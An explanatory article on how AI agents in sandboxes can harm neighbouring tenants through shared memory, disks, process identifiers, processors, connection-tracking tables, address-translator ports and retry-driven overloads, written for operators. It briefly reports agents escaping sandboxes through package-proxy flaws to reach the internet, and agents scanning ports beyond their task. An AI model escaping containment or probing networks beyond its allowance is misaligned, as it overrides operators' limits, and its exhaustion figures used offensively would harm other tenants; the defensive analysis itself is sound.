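# Side effects of sandboxed AI agents through shared infrastructure and resource exhaustion

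## What does a sandbox separate, and what does it leave shared?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Many of these actions run code that no person has reviewed, so operators usually put each agent in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what the code can read, change or reach. Sandboxes usually share a server, which may hold hundreds or thousands of them, all using the same memory, processors, disks and network connections. An agent can therefore slow or stop work in other sandboxes even if it stays within every limit on what it may read or change. Such harm is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not require.

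In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory use of coding agents working on software projects, each in its own sandbox. In a small experiment, they then replayed three of these recordings side by side on one machine. The first session peaked at 421 MB, and the other two, both copies of a single recording, peaked at 406 MB each. If all three peaked at once, they would need about 1,233 MB, but the experiment gave them 1,100 MB. When memory ran short, the kernel, the core of the operating system that allocates memory, ended one of the two identical processes (an out-of-memory kill) and the other survived.

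These were replays at fifty times normal speed, under a ceiling the researchers had deliberately set low. Such a kill would have done more harm to a live agent. Zheng and colleagues point out that it erases minutes of accumulated context, and that a restarted agent tends to take a different route through the task.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass through the loop, the model makes a tool call by writing the name of a tool and its arguments. The software around the model starts a process inside the sandbox to carry out the request, then returns the output to the model, which usually runs on other machines. Reading a file uses almost no memory, while a compiler may use gigabytes. Between calls the sandbox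 keeps running, mostly idle, because later commands depend on the files and programs that earlier ones left behind.

A tenant is anyone or anything that shares a machine or service with others. A thousand agents working for one laboratory on shared machines are tenants, just as competing customers of a cloud company are.

### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

The most common sandbox is the container, which shares its host's operating system kernel. Linux builds containers mainly from namespaces and control groups, or cgroups. According to the Linux manual's *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy of it. Each container therefore appears to have its own process list, file tree and network interfaces. Namespaces don't limit how much of a resource those processes use. Cgroups measure that use and can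 limit it, but the limit is optional. When Zheng and colleagues measured 144 agent tasks, they ran each one in an isolated container with no resource limit.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs, to combine the hardware-backed boundary of a virtual machine with close to the size and speed of a container. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, so it uses the most memory and takes the longest to start.

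The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek uses all of these in DSec, the platform on which it trains and tests its agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes which work uses each one.

| Sandbox | What it has to itself | What it shares on the machine | Typical work in DSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A private view of files, processes and network | The kernel and all the hardware | Software engineering, general tool use |
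| MicroVM | A small kernel | The hardware and the host software that runs the microVMs | Security-sensitive tasks |
| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system | The hardware and the host software that runs the virtual machines | Android, graphical programs |

One type can also run inside another. DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines, so the containers share their virtual machine's kernel rather than the physical server's.

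### The layers underneath

Containers on the same host share its kernel, including the kernel's tables of processes and connections, its cache of recently read files, and its scheduler. Virtual machines of either size eliminate most of this sharing, but little of the sharing outside the kernel.

Sandboxes can also share a processor. Two may run on the two hardware threads of a single core, and cores on the same chip compete for the last-level cache and memory bandwidth. Huang and colleagues timed a chess-playing program while unrelated work took up half the machine's capacity, and each step took 45.2% longer than it did alone. Better scheduling cut the slowdown to 17.3%. They accepted the remaining slowdown as tolerable, attributing most of it to lower clock speeds under load and to contention for cache and memory bandwidth.

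Sandboxes on the same machine share its memory and disk space, so a gigabyte that one sandbox holds is unavailable to the others. They also share the disk's limited speed, and just starting sandboxes can use it up. In a DeepSeek test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, downloading every container's files in full wrote more than 1,600 GB to each machine's disk. The batch took 1.7 times as long as when the system fetched only the parts in use.

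Traffic leaving the machine passes through shared network hardware, and often through a firewall or address translator. These devices record each connection in a connection-tracking table, which holds a limited number of entries.

Other shared resources are outside the machine, so the choice of sandbox does not affect them. Agents install software from package mirrors, which are local copies of public repositories, and reach outside services through common gateways. DeepSeek runs several instances of each because an outage can make agents fail their tasks and corrupt the scores used to train its models. Agents may also share model servers, and an agent cannot tell a crowded server from a slow model because both delay the answer.

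### Permission isolation and performance isolation

The word "isolation" often refers to either of two guarantees. Permission isolation prevents one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another. Performance isolation prevents one tenant's resource use from slowing or stopping another's work.

A permission check applies to one operation at a time, such as a process opening a particular file. A sandbox has to let programs request more memory, start processes and open connections, because ordinary programs do these things constantly, and the harm comes from the total. Even a sandbox that has no bugs and blocks every forbidden read and write can let the agent inside it use up memory that another sandbox on the same machine needs.

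In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed "denial of use" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as a security violation separate from reading or modifying information without authority. Their examples included crashing the system, disrupting a scheduling algorithm and firing a bullet into the computer. They noted that the person responsible may be unable to read or alter anything, and may be an otherwise legitimate user. Like most of the field, they then concentrated on controlling access, but they warned that a narrow focus on access mechanisms could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

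Sandlock, a sandbox for agent code on a developer's own computer, has much the same emphasis. Wang and Zheng (2026) report that it starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, needs no administrator rights and passed all ten of their checks, most of which tested whether it blocked forbidden files and network addresses. Their threat model, the list of dangers the design is meant to handle, excludes deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources that the whole machine shares. This is because Sandlock doesn't use cgroups. Instead, a supervising process adds up the memory that programs request, and it misses memory that grows in other ways. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code that takes too much by accident. For hostile code from several tenants they recommend a microVM, which is good advice for kernel structures, but the processor caches, disk bandwidth and package mirror are still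 shared.

Performance isolation can also fail without a crash. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the work of an agent whose job was to make algorithms run faster, and scored the same finished programs under different conditions. Repeat runs changed the scores by an average of 1% when each sandbox had its full share of the machine reserved, and by 77% when the sandboxes competed for resources. The standard deviation across the 32 tasks was 278%, so a few tasks probably account for much of the 77% average, and contention can raise a score as well as lower it. Still, an agent that relies on such timings would mistake the effects of its neighbours' activity for the quality of its own code, even with every file in its sandbox intact.

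None of this is a sandbox escape, in which an agent breaks through the boundary. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did so in 2026, using previously unknown flaws in a package proxy to reach the open internet.

### Why operators promise more than they have

An operator could prevent much of this by reserving all the resources each sandbox might ever need. Few do, because agents spend much of their time waiting. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which two agents each need one processor every other second and wait for the model in between. Giving each agent its own processor wastes half the capacity, whereas the two could share one without slowing either down if their turns alternate. This practice is called overcommit, which means promising tenants more of a resource in total than exists, on the expectation that they will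 not all use it at once.

In DeepSeek's report of September 2026, about 90% of sandboxes, both containers and microVMs, used on average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. This low usage has let DeepSeek run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server. Huang and colleagues have seen these loads run stably and do not present them as hard limits. On one sampled day, a server peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. One unit of the platform has about 160 servers, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total, and at its peak about 380,000 sandboxes are alive at once. That is roughly a dozen sandboxes per core and 650 MB of memory for each sandbox (somewhat more if part of the peak ran on the cloud machines that DeepSeek uses for overflow). By comparison, the report's sample request is for four cores and 4 GB of memory.

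Memory is harder to overcommit than processor time, because an idle sandbox gives back its processor but keeps its memory. Operators are just as tempted to overcommit it, though. Zheng and colleagues found that the software around a coding agent occupies about 185 MB when idle, but peaks during tool calls can reach 2 to 4 GB. A machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 such agents if the operator reserves memory for the peaks, yet 64 idle agents need only about 12 GB. MicroVMs add to memory use because each guest caches its own copy of files that its neighbours are also reading. DeepSeek let microVMs share one copy of their read-only files, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. This sharing doesn't let an agent alter another's files, but it gives up some separation to fit more tenants on the machine.

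Cost is another reason to overcommit hardware. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. As models get cheaper, idle sandboxes account for a larger share of the total cost. Commercial providers also overcommit. E2B assigns physical memory only when a sandbox uses it, and Modal lets sandboxes exceed their guaranteed processor share when spare capacity is available.

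The usual safeguard is a quota, a limit on how much of a resource a tenant may use, enforced from outside the agent. DSec sets such limits for its sandboxes, but under overcommit they can add up to more than the machine has. The machine can then run out even when every tenant stays within its quota.

Whether that happens depends on timing, and agents' demands for resources can coincide. A single DeepSeek job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes within a short window, and all of them begin by preparing their software. Later, several agents may receive responses from the model at the same moment and start heavy tools together. Li and colleagues ran the same scientific computing tasks on a 56-core allocation under both policies. With full reservations, the processors averaged 23% use over six hours. With overcommit, the machine admitted the whole workload within the first hour, then ran at 100%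 for the next hour while memory use kept climbing.

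## How can one sandbox exhaust the memory, processor time or disk of its neighbours?

When a sandbox takes too much processor time, its neighbours slow down, then recover once the load drops. Memory and disk space stay occupied until a program releases them, so running out of either can stop a neighbour's work completely.

### From a memory request to an out-of-memory kill

When a program asks for memory, Linux normally grants it only a range of addresses. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, the kernel assigns physical memory, in small blocks called pages, when the program first writes to those addresses. A sandbox on a nearly full machine can therefore be granted 4 GB and then cause a shortage minutes later, as it writes to that memory.

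Most pages hold either cached copies of files or the working data of running programs. The kernel can discard a cached file quickly, because the disk has a copy. It must write working data to swap, an area of disk set aside for this purpose, before it can free the memory. Both operations are called reclaim. When free memory falls below one threshold, the next allocation wakes a background process that starts reclaiming. Below a second, lower threshold, a program that requests memory has to wait while the kernel frees some.

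That wait falls on whichever program next requests memory, even if its sandbox uses very little. Reclaim can also discard cached files that a neighbour was about to read again, so the neighbour has to fetch them from disk. Li and colleagues point out that pages held by idle sandboxes, whose agents are waiting for the model, can push a working neighbour's data into swap. So a memory shortage may slow several sandboxes well before the system kills any process.

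If reclaim cannot free enough, the kernel kills a process. The code that chooses the victim, in Debian's *oom_kill.c*, gives each process a score:

score = physical memory + swap + page tables + (adjustment × total memory ÷ 1,000)

Page tables are the kernel's maps from a program's addresses to physical pages. The operator or the platform can set the adjustment to a number between −1,000 and 1,000, and −1,000 exempts a process from being killed. The kernel kills the process with the highest score. A comment in the code explains that removing the largest user of memory makes another shortage less likely.

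The score does not depend on which process caused the shortage. Suppose one sandbox has run a 3 GB process for an hour when a neighbour's process grows from almost nothing to 2 GB and uses up the last free memory. If both processes have the same score adjustment, the kernel kills the 3 GB process.

The kernel also scores processes rather than sandboxes when choosing what to kill. A sandbox that spreads 4 GB across forty compiler processes has about 100 MB in each, so a neighbour's single 500 MB process scores higher than any of them. A microVM's memory, by contrast, belongs to one process on the host, so killing that process ends the whole virtual machine and everything the agent was running in it.

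If a sandbox reaches the memory limit of its own cgroup, the kernel chooses a process to kill only from that cgroup. But if the whole machine runs out of memory, the kernel chooses from the processes of every sandbox.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, sets each container's adjustment based on how much memory the operator reserved for it. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, containers with no reservations get +1,000, and those whose reservations equal their limits get −997. For most others, the adjustment is 1,000 minus the share of the machine's memory reserved for the container, in thousandths. The table applies this rule to a 64 GB machine without swap, assuming each container runs one process and ignoring page tables. Scores are in thousandths of total memory.

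| Memory reserved | Memory in use | Adjustment | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB, with a higher limit | 4 GB | +992 | 1,055 |
| None | 0.5 GB | +1,000 | 1,008 |
| 4 GB, with a higher limit | 4 GB | +938 | 1,000 |
| 4 GB, equal to the limit | 4 GB | −997 | −935 |

The container using eight times its reservation is killed first. The next uses only 0.5 GB, but because it reserved nothing, it is killed before a container that uses 4 GB and reserved all of it. In a batch of identical sandboxes, the adjustments are the same, so the largest process is killed first.

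Kubernetes tries to free memory before the kernel has to kill processes. By default, it starts removing containers when a Linux machine has less than 100 MB of available memory, but it checks only every ten seconds. Zheng and colleagues found that agents' memory bursts last one or two seconds, so a burst can begin and exhaust the machine's memory between two checks. The kernel's out-of-memory killer then acts before Kubernetes does. The Kubernetes documentation lists this delay as a known issue.

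### Forty sandboxes on one machine

A machine with 64 GB of memory might run 40 sandboxes, each with a limit of 4 GB but normally using 0.5 GB. Together they use 20 GB, but their limits add up to 160 GB, which is two and a half times the machine's memory even before counting what the kernel needs. This is an ordinary degree of overcommit.

A sandbox that bursts to its limit needs an extra 3.5 GB, so *k* sandboxes bursting at once bring the total to 20 + 3.5*k* GB. Twelve can burst together and fit in memory, using 62 GB, but a thirteenth raises the total to 65.5 GB and forces the kernel to kill a process, even though no sandbox has exceeded its limit. To prevent this, the operator could run only 16 sandboxes with 4 GB each, or keep all 40 and cut their limits to 1.6 GB each.

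Whether thirteen bursts ever coincide depends on how the sandboxes' activities are related. Suppose each spends 5% of its time at its limit, independently of the others. On average two are bursting, and the chance that at least thirteen are doing so at a given moment comes from the binomial distribution:

P(*X* ≥ 13) = Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(40 − *k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 40, ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁸

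This is about 4 in 100 million. The machine would be short of memory for slightly more than one second a year, and an operator seeing this might reasonably add more sandboxes.

Now suppose all 40 sandboxes start their tests together and each reaches its limit. They need 160 GB, and the machine is certain to run out. The average over a day could still be 5% per sandbox, so an operator who looked only at averages would see no difference between the two cases.

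The bursts need not line up exactly. Suppose all 40 sandboxes go through a testing phase together, which takes up a sixth of each job, and each sandbox bursts only in that phase, at random, for 30% of the time. Each sandbox is still at its limit for 5% of the job, but during the testing phase the probability that at least thirteen burst at once is about 42%.

When copies of one agent start in the same batch, their bursts of resource use are correlated because they have shared causes. The copies begin at the same time and prepare the same kind of environment. If they have the same task, they read the same files and are likely to run similar commands in a similar order, because they use the same model. They also end by running the same test suite, which needs about the same amount of memory in every copy.

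DSec has much of this structure. Huang and colleagues report that a typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes, and that each goes through setup, a series of tool calls and a test phase. The sandboxes are probably most synchronized during setup, because the job cannot use a sandbox until its environment is ready. The later phases have no fixed length, so the sandboxes gradually become less synchronized.

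Jobs on DSec also contain fewer identical sandboxes than their size suggests. The median container image (the packaged files a container starts from) serves only three containers in a job, so most sandboxes in a batch have different software and probably different memory needs. DSec spreads them out by sending each new sandbox to the least loaded of a few randomly chosen machines. But a job of 32,000 sandboxes spread evenly over 160 machines would still put 200 on each. The risk lies somewhere between the independent and synchronised cases, and operators would have to measure it on their own workloads.

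A test of another system suggests that both the number of sandboxes and the timing of their memory growth matter. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes software that fits many agents' sandboxes into a fixed memory budget, partly by controlling how fast their memory use grows. With 8 GB available, the full system had no out-of-memory events and finished in 1,276 seconds. Without the control on memory growth, it had three such events and took 1,841 seconds. The version that ran out of memory also used more memory at its peak, even though its peak concurrency was lower (27 against 34). Three events are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

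### Disk space, file counts and write speed

Sandboxes that store files on the same filesystem share its free space. If one sandbox writes hundreds of gigabytes and fills the disk, programs in all of them fail when they need even a few more kilobytes. Compilers, package installers and databases all write temporary files, so a full disk can break tasks that have little to do with storage.

Some of the data may come from records that the platform keeps for a tenant. DSec stores the output of each command so that users can collect it later. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran `yes`, which prints the same line until stopped, and the stored output grew to tens of gigabytes. The agent had not created any large files itself, so checking the files in its working directory would have missed the problem.

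Kubernetes counts logs as part of a container's disk use for this reason. By default it intervenes when the machine's main filesystem is less than 10% free, or when the filesystem for images is less than 15% free. It first deletes dead containers and unused images. If that does not free enough space, it ranks the remaining containers by disk use and starts shutting them down, without giving them time to save their work. A later sandbox that needs a deleted image must download it again.

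A filesystem can also run out of inodes while it still has plenty of free space. An inode is a small entry that holds details such as a file's size and location, and every file and directory needs one. Many filesystems have a fixed number of inodes, set when the filesystem is created, so a million empty files can use them all. An agent could exhaust the inodes by repeatedly installing packages that contain thousands of small files. Other sandboxes on that filesystem then cannot create any new files.

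Kubernetes monitors free inodes and by default acts when fewer than 5% remain. It cannot reserve inodes for a container, so it cannot identify which containers have used more than their share. It chooses what to shut down by priority, so a low-priority sandbox with only a few files may be stopped before a higher-priority one that created a million.

Write speed is a separate limit. When a program writes to a file, Linux usually puts the data in memory, lets the program continue, and copies the data to the disk later. A sandbox can therefore quickly build up a large backlog that competes with its neighbours' reads and writes. Linux does not always attribute these delayed writes to the sandbox that caused them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* lists five filesystems that support this, including ext4 and XFS. On other filesystems, the kernel attributes the writes to the machine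 as a whole.

A memory shortage also makes the disk busier. The kernel has to write out any unwritten file data in a page before it can reuse that page, and moving programs' working data to swap adds more writes. So a burst of memory use in one sandbox can slow a neighbour that has enough memory but is waiting for the disk.

Ordinary setup work can also load a disk heavily. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of giving a batch of sandboxes the same project files and tools, using recorded tool calls so that the agents' behaviour did not vary. Each sandbox either unpacked its own compressed archive or mounted shared read-only images. Unpacking wrote roughly 5.5 times as much data, with a peak write rate 3.4 times as high, and the batch took 79 minutes instead of 45. Unpacking also takes processor time, so disk traffic accounts for only part of the extra 34 minutes. Any sandbox already working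 on those machines would have shared the disk with this traffic.

### Process identifiers and other kernel tables

Linux gives every process and thread an identifier from a finite range. The kernel's maximum is 4,194,304, according to Red Hat's *Configuring PID limits*, but some installations set a default as low as 32,768. A container has its own numbering, but each of its processes also takes an identifier from the kernel's range, which all the containers share.

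A program can use up process identifiers with very little memory. The classic case is a fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself, which then start more copies. If the number of processes doubles each round, one process becomes 32,768 after fifteen rounds. The Linux kernel documentation gives a reason for limiting the number of processes separately from memory, which is that a fork bomb is likely to exhaust the available identifiers before it reaches a memory limit. An agent could create a slower version by mistake, for example with a test script that restarts itself whenever it fails and never waits for the earlier copies to finish.

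Once the process identifiers run out, nothing on that kernel can start a new process. Running a command in a sandbox means starting a process, so other agents' next commands will fail even if their sandboxes have free memory and idle processors. The shortage also affects the host's own management programs. Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* warns that it can stop the software that supervises containers, which an operator would use to remove the offending sandbox. Kubernetes can shut containers down when identifiers run low, but it checks at intervals, and a fast-growing set of processes can reach the limit between checks.

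A limit on each container's process identifiers confines a single fork bomb, but the limits can still add up to more identifiers than the machine has. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a machine has 262,144 identifiers and fewer than 250 pods (a pod is one or more containers that run as a unit), so a limit of 1,000 per pod keeps the total below the number available. Red Hat's managed OpenShift service, which is built on Kubernetes, allows 4,096 per pod by default. Eight pods at that limit would use every identifier on a machine with 32,768.

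The kernel keeps many other records in memory, including those for files, directory names and network sockets. It can discard some of these when memory runs short, but most of its internal data has to stay in memory until the program that caused it releases it. Cgroups count the main types of kernel memory against each sandbox, but the Linux kernel documentation describes this accounting as "not completely water-tight".

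The out-of-memory killer can miss this memory because its score for a process includes page tables but not the other records that the kernel keeps for that process. A process with thousands of open sockets may therefore get a low score while the kernel kills larger processes that had little to do with the shortage. For extreme cases, the code in *oom_kill.c* checks whether kernel memory has grown larger than all the memory used by programs and cached files, and if so prints a breakdown to help the operator find the cause.

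A fork bomb inside a microVM fills only that microVM's process table. DSec's containers share virtual machines, so a container that exhausts the process table affects the other containers in its virtual machine but not the rest of the server.

### Processor time

The kernel can take a processor away from a program at almost any moment. If two sandboxes each have enough work to keep a processor constantly busy, but only one processor is available, each can get half of its time and will take about twice as long to finish. The delay causes a failure only where there is a deadline, such as a time limit on a command or on a move in a game.

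However, a sandbox can receive its full share of processor time and still get less done, because other parts of the chip are shared too. According to the Linux kernel documentation, cgroups also divide processor time without accounting for how fast the processor is running.

The kernel can schedule different programs on a core's two hardware threads, known as siblings, as if they were separate processors. But the siblings share the circuits that carry out instructions and the core's own small caches, so each usually runs more slowly when the other is busy.

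The last-level cache holds data that any of the chip's cores used recently. A sandbox that works through a large dataset can push its neighbours' data out of the cache, so they have to fetch it again from main memory, which takes much longer. The connection to main memory also has limited bandwidth, so a program that moves a lot of data can delay others even if it runs on different cores.

In their chess test, Huang and colleagues varied the background work from 10% to 50% of the machine's capacity and compared three ways of scheduling it. The 45.2% slowdown occurred at 50%, with no protection for the chess program. Even at half load, background work can run on every core, because each core has two threads.

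They then gave the background work the lowest scheduling priority, so that it would give up a processor whenever the chess program needed one. This improved the chess program's response time by at most 3.4%. The kernel applies the priority to each hardware thread separately, so while the chess program ran on one thread of a core, the kernel filled the other with background work, and the two competed for the core's resources.

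Adding core scheduling made a much larger difference. The Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling* explains that this feature lets an operator put programs into groups, and the kernel then avoids running programs from different groups on the same core at once. If no suitable program is ready, the kernel leaves the sibling thread idle, even when other work is waiting. Linux's developers built the feature mainly to defend against attacks in which a program on one thread extracts data from its sibling, so in DSec a tool for permission isolation also improves performance isolation. The extra coordination takes time, and on a lightly loaded machine core scheduling can reduce performance more than turning the second threads off would.

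With both measures in place, the chess program ran close to its undisturbed speed at low background loads and took 17.3% longer at 50% load. Core scheduling eliminated roughly three-fifths of the original slowdown, which suggests competition between sibling threads had caused most of it. This result is for one program, and a program that relied more on memory would probably have gained less.

Part of the remaining slowdown came from contention for cache and memory bandwidth. Linux and some processors offer ways to divide these up, though DeepSeek chose not to limit memory bandwidth. Lower clock speed, the other main cause, is harder to prevent. A modern processor slows down as more of its cores start work, to stay within its limits on power and heat, so a sandbox can slow down when its neighbours are busy even if it has a whole core reserved for it.

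## How can one sandbox exhaust a network that others use?

A sandbox that uses up memory or processor time usually harms only the sandboxes on the same machine, but one that sends too much network traffic can disrupt work on other machines. Its traffic passes through firewalls, address translators and links that may serve hundreds of servers, and it often goes to services that every sandbox uses.

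### The connection-tracking table

A firewall usually lets machines inside a network open connections to the outside but blocks connections started from outside. To distinguish replies from unsolicited packets, it must keep a record of the connections that the inside machines opened. The firewall rules described in AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* work this way. They allow replies even if they would otherwise block incoming traffic.

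An address translator lets many machines share one public address. Replies to these machines all arrive at that address, so the translator must record which machine opened each connection.

Both devices keep this information in a connection-tracking table. Each entry holds the addresses and port numbers at both ends of a connection, the protocol, the connection's state and a timer. (A port is a number that distinguishes one connection from others at the same address.) The entry needs a timer because a computer that crashes may never send the packet that closes its connection.

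When the table is full, the device cannot record a new connection, so it drops the packets that would open one. Existing connections keep working because they already have entries. A download in progress will finish, but no sandbox behind the device can start another, regardless of which sandbox filled the table. The device usually drops the packets without sending an error message, so programs wait until they time out, as they would on a slow network.

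A container can exhaust the network for others even if it has its own network namespace, because traffic from all the containers normally leaves through the host's network, and the host records their connections in one table. Linux applies the same limit to every namespace, although in *netfilter*, lvxiafei (2025) proposed letting operators set a lower limit for each.

The number of entries follows Little's law, a general result about queues:

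entries held = new connections per second × seconds the device remembers each one

The Linux kernel documentation's *Netfilter Conntrack Sysfs variables* gives the default settings for the connection-tracking table. An unanswered attempt to open a connection over TCP, the protocol that carries most web and package downloads, stays in the table for 120 seconds. The table's default limit grows with the machine's memory but stops at 262,144 connections, so a machine with 8 GB of memory has the same limit as one with 512 GB.

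Suppose the sandboxes behind one Linux firewall make 2,000 unanswered connection attempts a second. These attempts take up 2,000 × 120 = 240,000 entries in the table, about 92% of the limit, which leaves 22,144 for all other traffic. At 2,185 a second, unanswered attempts alone would fill the table.

This takes almost no bandwidth. Each attempt needs one packet of about 74 bytes, so 2,000 attempts a second use about 1.2 megabits per second. AWS's *NAT gateway basics* describes address translators that start at 5 gigabits per second, roughly 4,000 times as much. A bandwidth limit low enough to stop these attempts would also make the sandbox useless for ordinary work, since a 150 MB package would take nearly 17 minutes to download.

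Port scans test many addresses and ports for a response, which produces many unanswered attempts. Huang and colleagues found DeepSeek's agents scanning ports for reachable package mirrors, and another developer's agent planned a much larger scan.

Linux has a partial defence against this. Before refusing a new connection, the kernel looks for an old entry to discard. According to a kernel change by Westphal, in *netfilter*, this search spares connections that have carried traffic in both directions. If unanswered attempts have filled the table, the kernel can nearly always find one to discard, and most neighbours can still connect. However, a neighbour that is waiting for its own first reply might lose its entry.

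The defence does not help with established connections that neither end has closed. Linux keeps these in the table for 432,000 seconds, or five days, after their last packet. By Little's law, abandoning 0.61 connections a second would eventually fill the table. A platform can abandon connections this way when it kills a microVM, because the guest kernel has no chance to send closing packets.

DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, or nearly 19,000 per server. If each sandbox abandoned three connections, a server with Linux's default settings would fill its connection-tracking table within five days, even if no single sandbox did anything unusual.

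Shorter idle timers reduce the risk. On its newest generation of servers, AWS stops tracking idle connections after 350 seconds by default, compared with five days on the others. However, the firewall may then stop tracking connections that are idle but still in use, such as a program's link to a database. AWS recommends that programs send a small packet at least every five minutes to keep such connections alive.

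Bandwidth graphs may not reveal a full connection-tracking table. Datadog, a monitoring software company, investigated errors that appeared when it updated one of its own services. AWS's bandwidth figures looked normal during the updates, but the number of packets dropped at the connection-tracking limit rose along with the errors and name lookup times. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — conntrack* describes two similar cases, at the companies loveholidays and Preply, in which full tables silently dropped customers' traffic.

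### Running out of ports

An address translator can also run out of ports. If two sandboxes connect to the same package server through one public address, the translator has to give each connection a different source port to match replies to connections. Port numbers have 16 bits, so one public address has at most 65,536 ports for each destination.

According to AWS, its translators support up to 55,000 simultaneous connections from each public address to each destination (a combination of address, port and protocol), and new connections beyond that limit fail. A batch of 32,000 sandboxes, the size of DeepSeek's largest jobs, would exceed the limit if each sandbox opened two connections to the same server at once. No sandbox behind the translator could then open a new connection to that server, even though the server was healthy and other sites still worked.

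Operators can allow more connections by adding public addresses to the translator. AWS raised the maximum from one address per translator to eight, enough for 440,000 connections to each destination (*Amazon increases NAT Gateway’s capacity to support concurrent connections*, 2023). But an account's default limit is two addresses per public translator, and the operator has to request more.

An outside service may also treat all the sandboxes that share an address as a single client. If one agent sends too many requests and the service blocks the address, every sandbox using it loses access.

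### Delay on a nearly full link

Bandwidth can run short too, and the delay grows much faster than the traffic. If transfers start at random, independent times and share a link equally, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average transfer time = time on an empty link ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the link's capacity in use. The table applies the formula to a 100 MB download over a 10 gigabit per second link.

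| Utilisation | Average transfer time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 s |
| 50% | 0.16 s |
| 80% | 0.40 s |
| 90% | 0.80 s |
| 95% | 1.6 s |
| 99% | 8.0 s |

The harm one sandbox does therefore depends on how busy the link already is. A sandbox that adds 15 percentage points to a link at 30% raises the average time from 0.11 to 0.15 seconds, which nobody would notice. The same traffic on a link at 80% quadruples the average, from 0.40 to 1.6 seconds. If demand exceeds capacity, packets queue until the device's buffers are full, and the device then drops the rest.

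The formula is probably optimistic for agents, because a batch of sandboxes may start its downloads together rather than at random times.

Network devices limit packets per second as well as bandwidth. An AWS NAT gateway initially handles one million packets per second and can scale up to ten million. A million 74-byte packets per second use only about 12% of its initial bandwidth of 5 gigabits per second, so a sandbox sending many tiny packets can reach the packet limit while the link looks mostly unused.

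### Services that every sandbox may call

Operators often restrict sandboxes to a short list of approved services, which protects the rest of the internet but concentrates the load on those services. DSec has a list for each sandbox and checks the address, port and protocol of its traffic. In one example, a sandbox may use PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, but not NPM, the one for JavaScript. These rules control which services a sandbox can contact, but it could still send an approved package mirror thousands of requests a second.

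All of DeepSeek's copies of a given mirror or gateway share one address, and its network switches redirect traffic within seconds if a copy fails. This works only if the remaining copies have spare capacity. If four copies of a mirror are each running at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other three would each need to run at 107%. An overload that brings down one copy could therefore bring down the others in turn.

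Name servers translate names such as pypi.org into network addresses, and most programs query one before connecting. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, explains that AWS limits how many packets per second each network interface can send to local AWS services, including the name server, and drops the excess. If all the containers on a machine share one interface, a container that makes too many lookups can use up the allowance. The other containers then cannot look up the addresses of services that are working normally.

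Many outside services limit how many requests a customer can make per minute. Sandboxes that use the same account share this allowance, even if they run on machines in different countries. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches between model providers, tested 100 simultaneous callers sharing a limit of 15 requests a minute. An equal split would have let each caller make only one request every 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

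An agent with a long conversation needs far more computation per call than one that has just started, so limiting the number of calls does not divide a shared model server's capacity evenly.

### How retries keep an overload going

Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original cause has ended. When a request times out, the caller usually sends it again. If the server still has the first copy in its queue, it has to process two requests to deliver one answer. The extra work makes more requests time out, which leads to more retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a single server whose queues stay full and which does almost no useful work long after the original disturbance has ended.

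*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of such failures. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a surge in requests, and continues because of a sustaining effect, such as retries. Bronson and colleagues consider the sustaining effect the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure. In a commentary, Brooker (2021) calls this point uncontroversial.

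Before the trigger, the system is in a vulnerable state, meaning it can handle its normal load but could not recover from a temporary overload. Operators accept this because running with less spare capacity is cheaper, which is also why they overcommit memory. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can use queueing models and simulations to predict when a service will be vulnerable.

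*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest about three days. Most cases came from public incident reports, which companies tend to write only for serious outages, so the typical failure is probably shorter. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for instance by dropping requests.

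Retries can keep a server overloaded indefinitely. Suppose each call makes up to four attempts, and the server does the full work for every attempt, even if the caller has given up. If every attempt times out, the load is four times normal, which is more than the server can handle if it normally runs above 25% of its capacity.

Agents can make this worse by adding their own retries. If a download tool makes four attempts and the model reruns the failed command twice, the mirror receives twelve requests for one package, and the threshold falls to about 8% of capacity.

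In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on a language model server. They sent calls at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With up to three retries per call, the load could reach 240% of capacity, and no call made during those twelve minutes received a complete answer.

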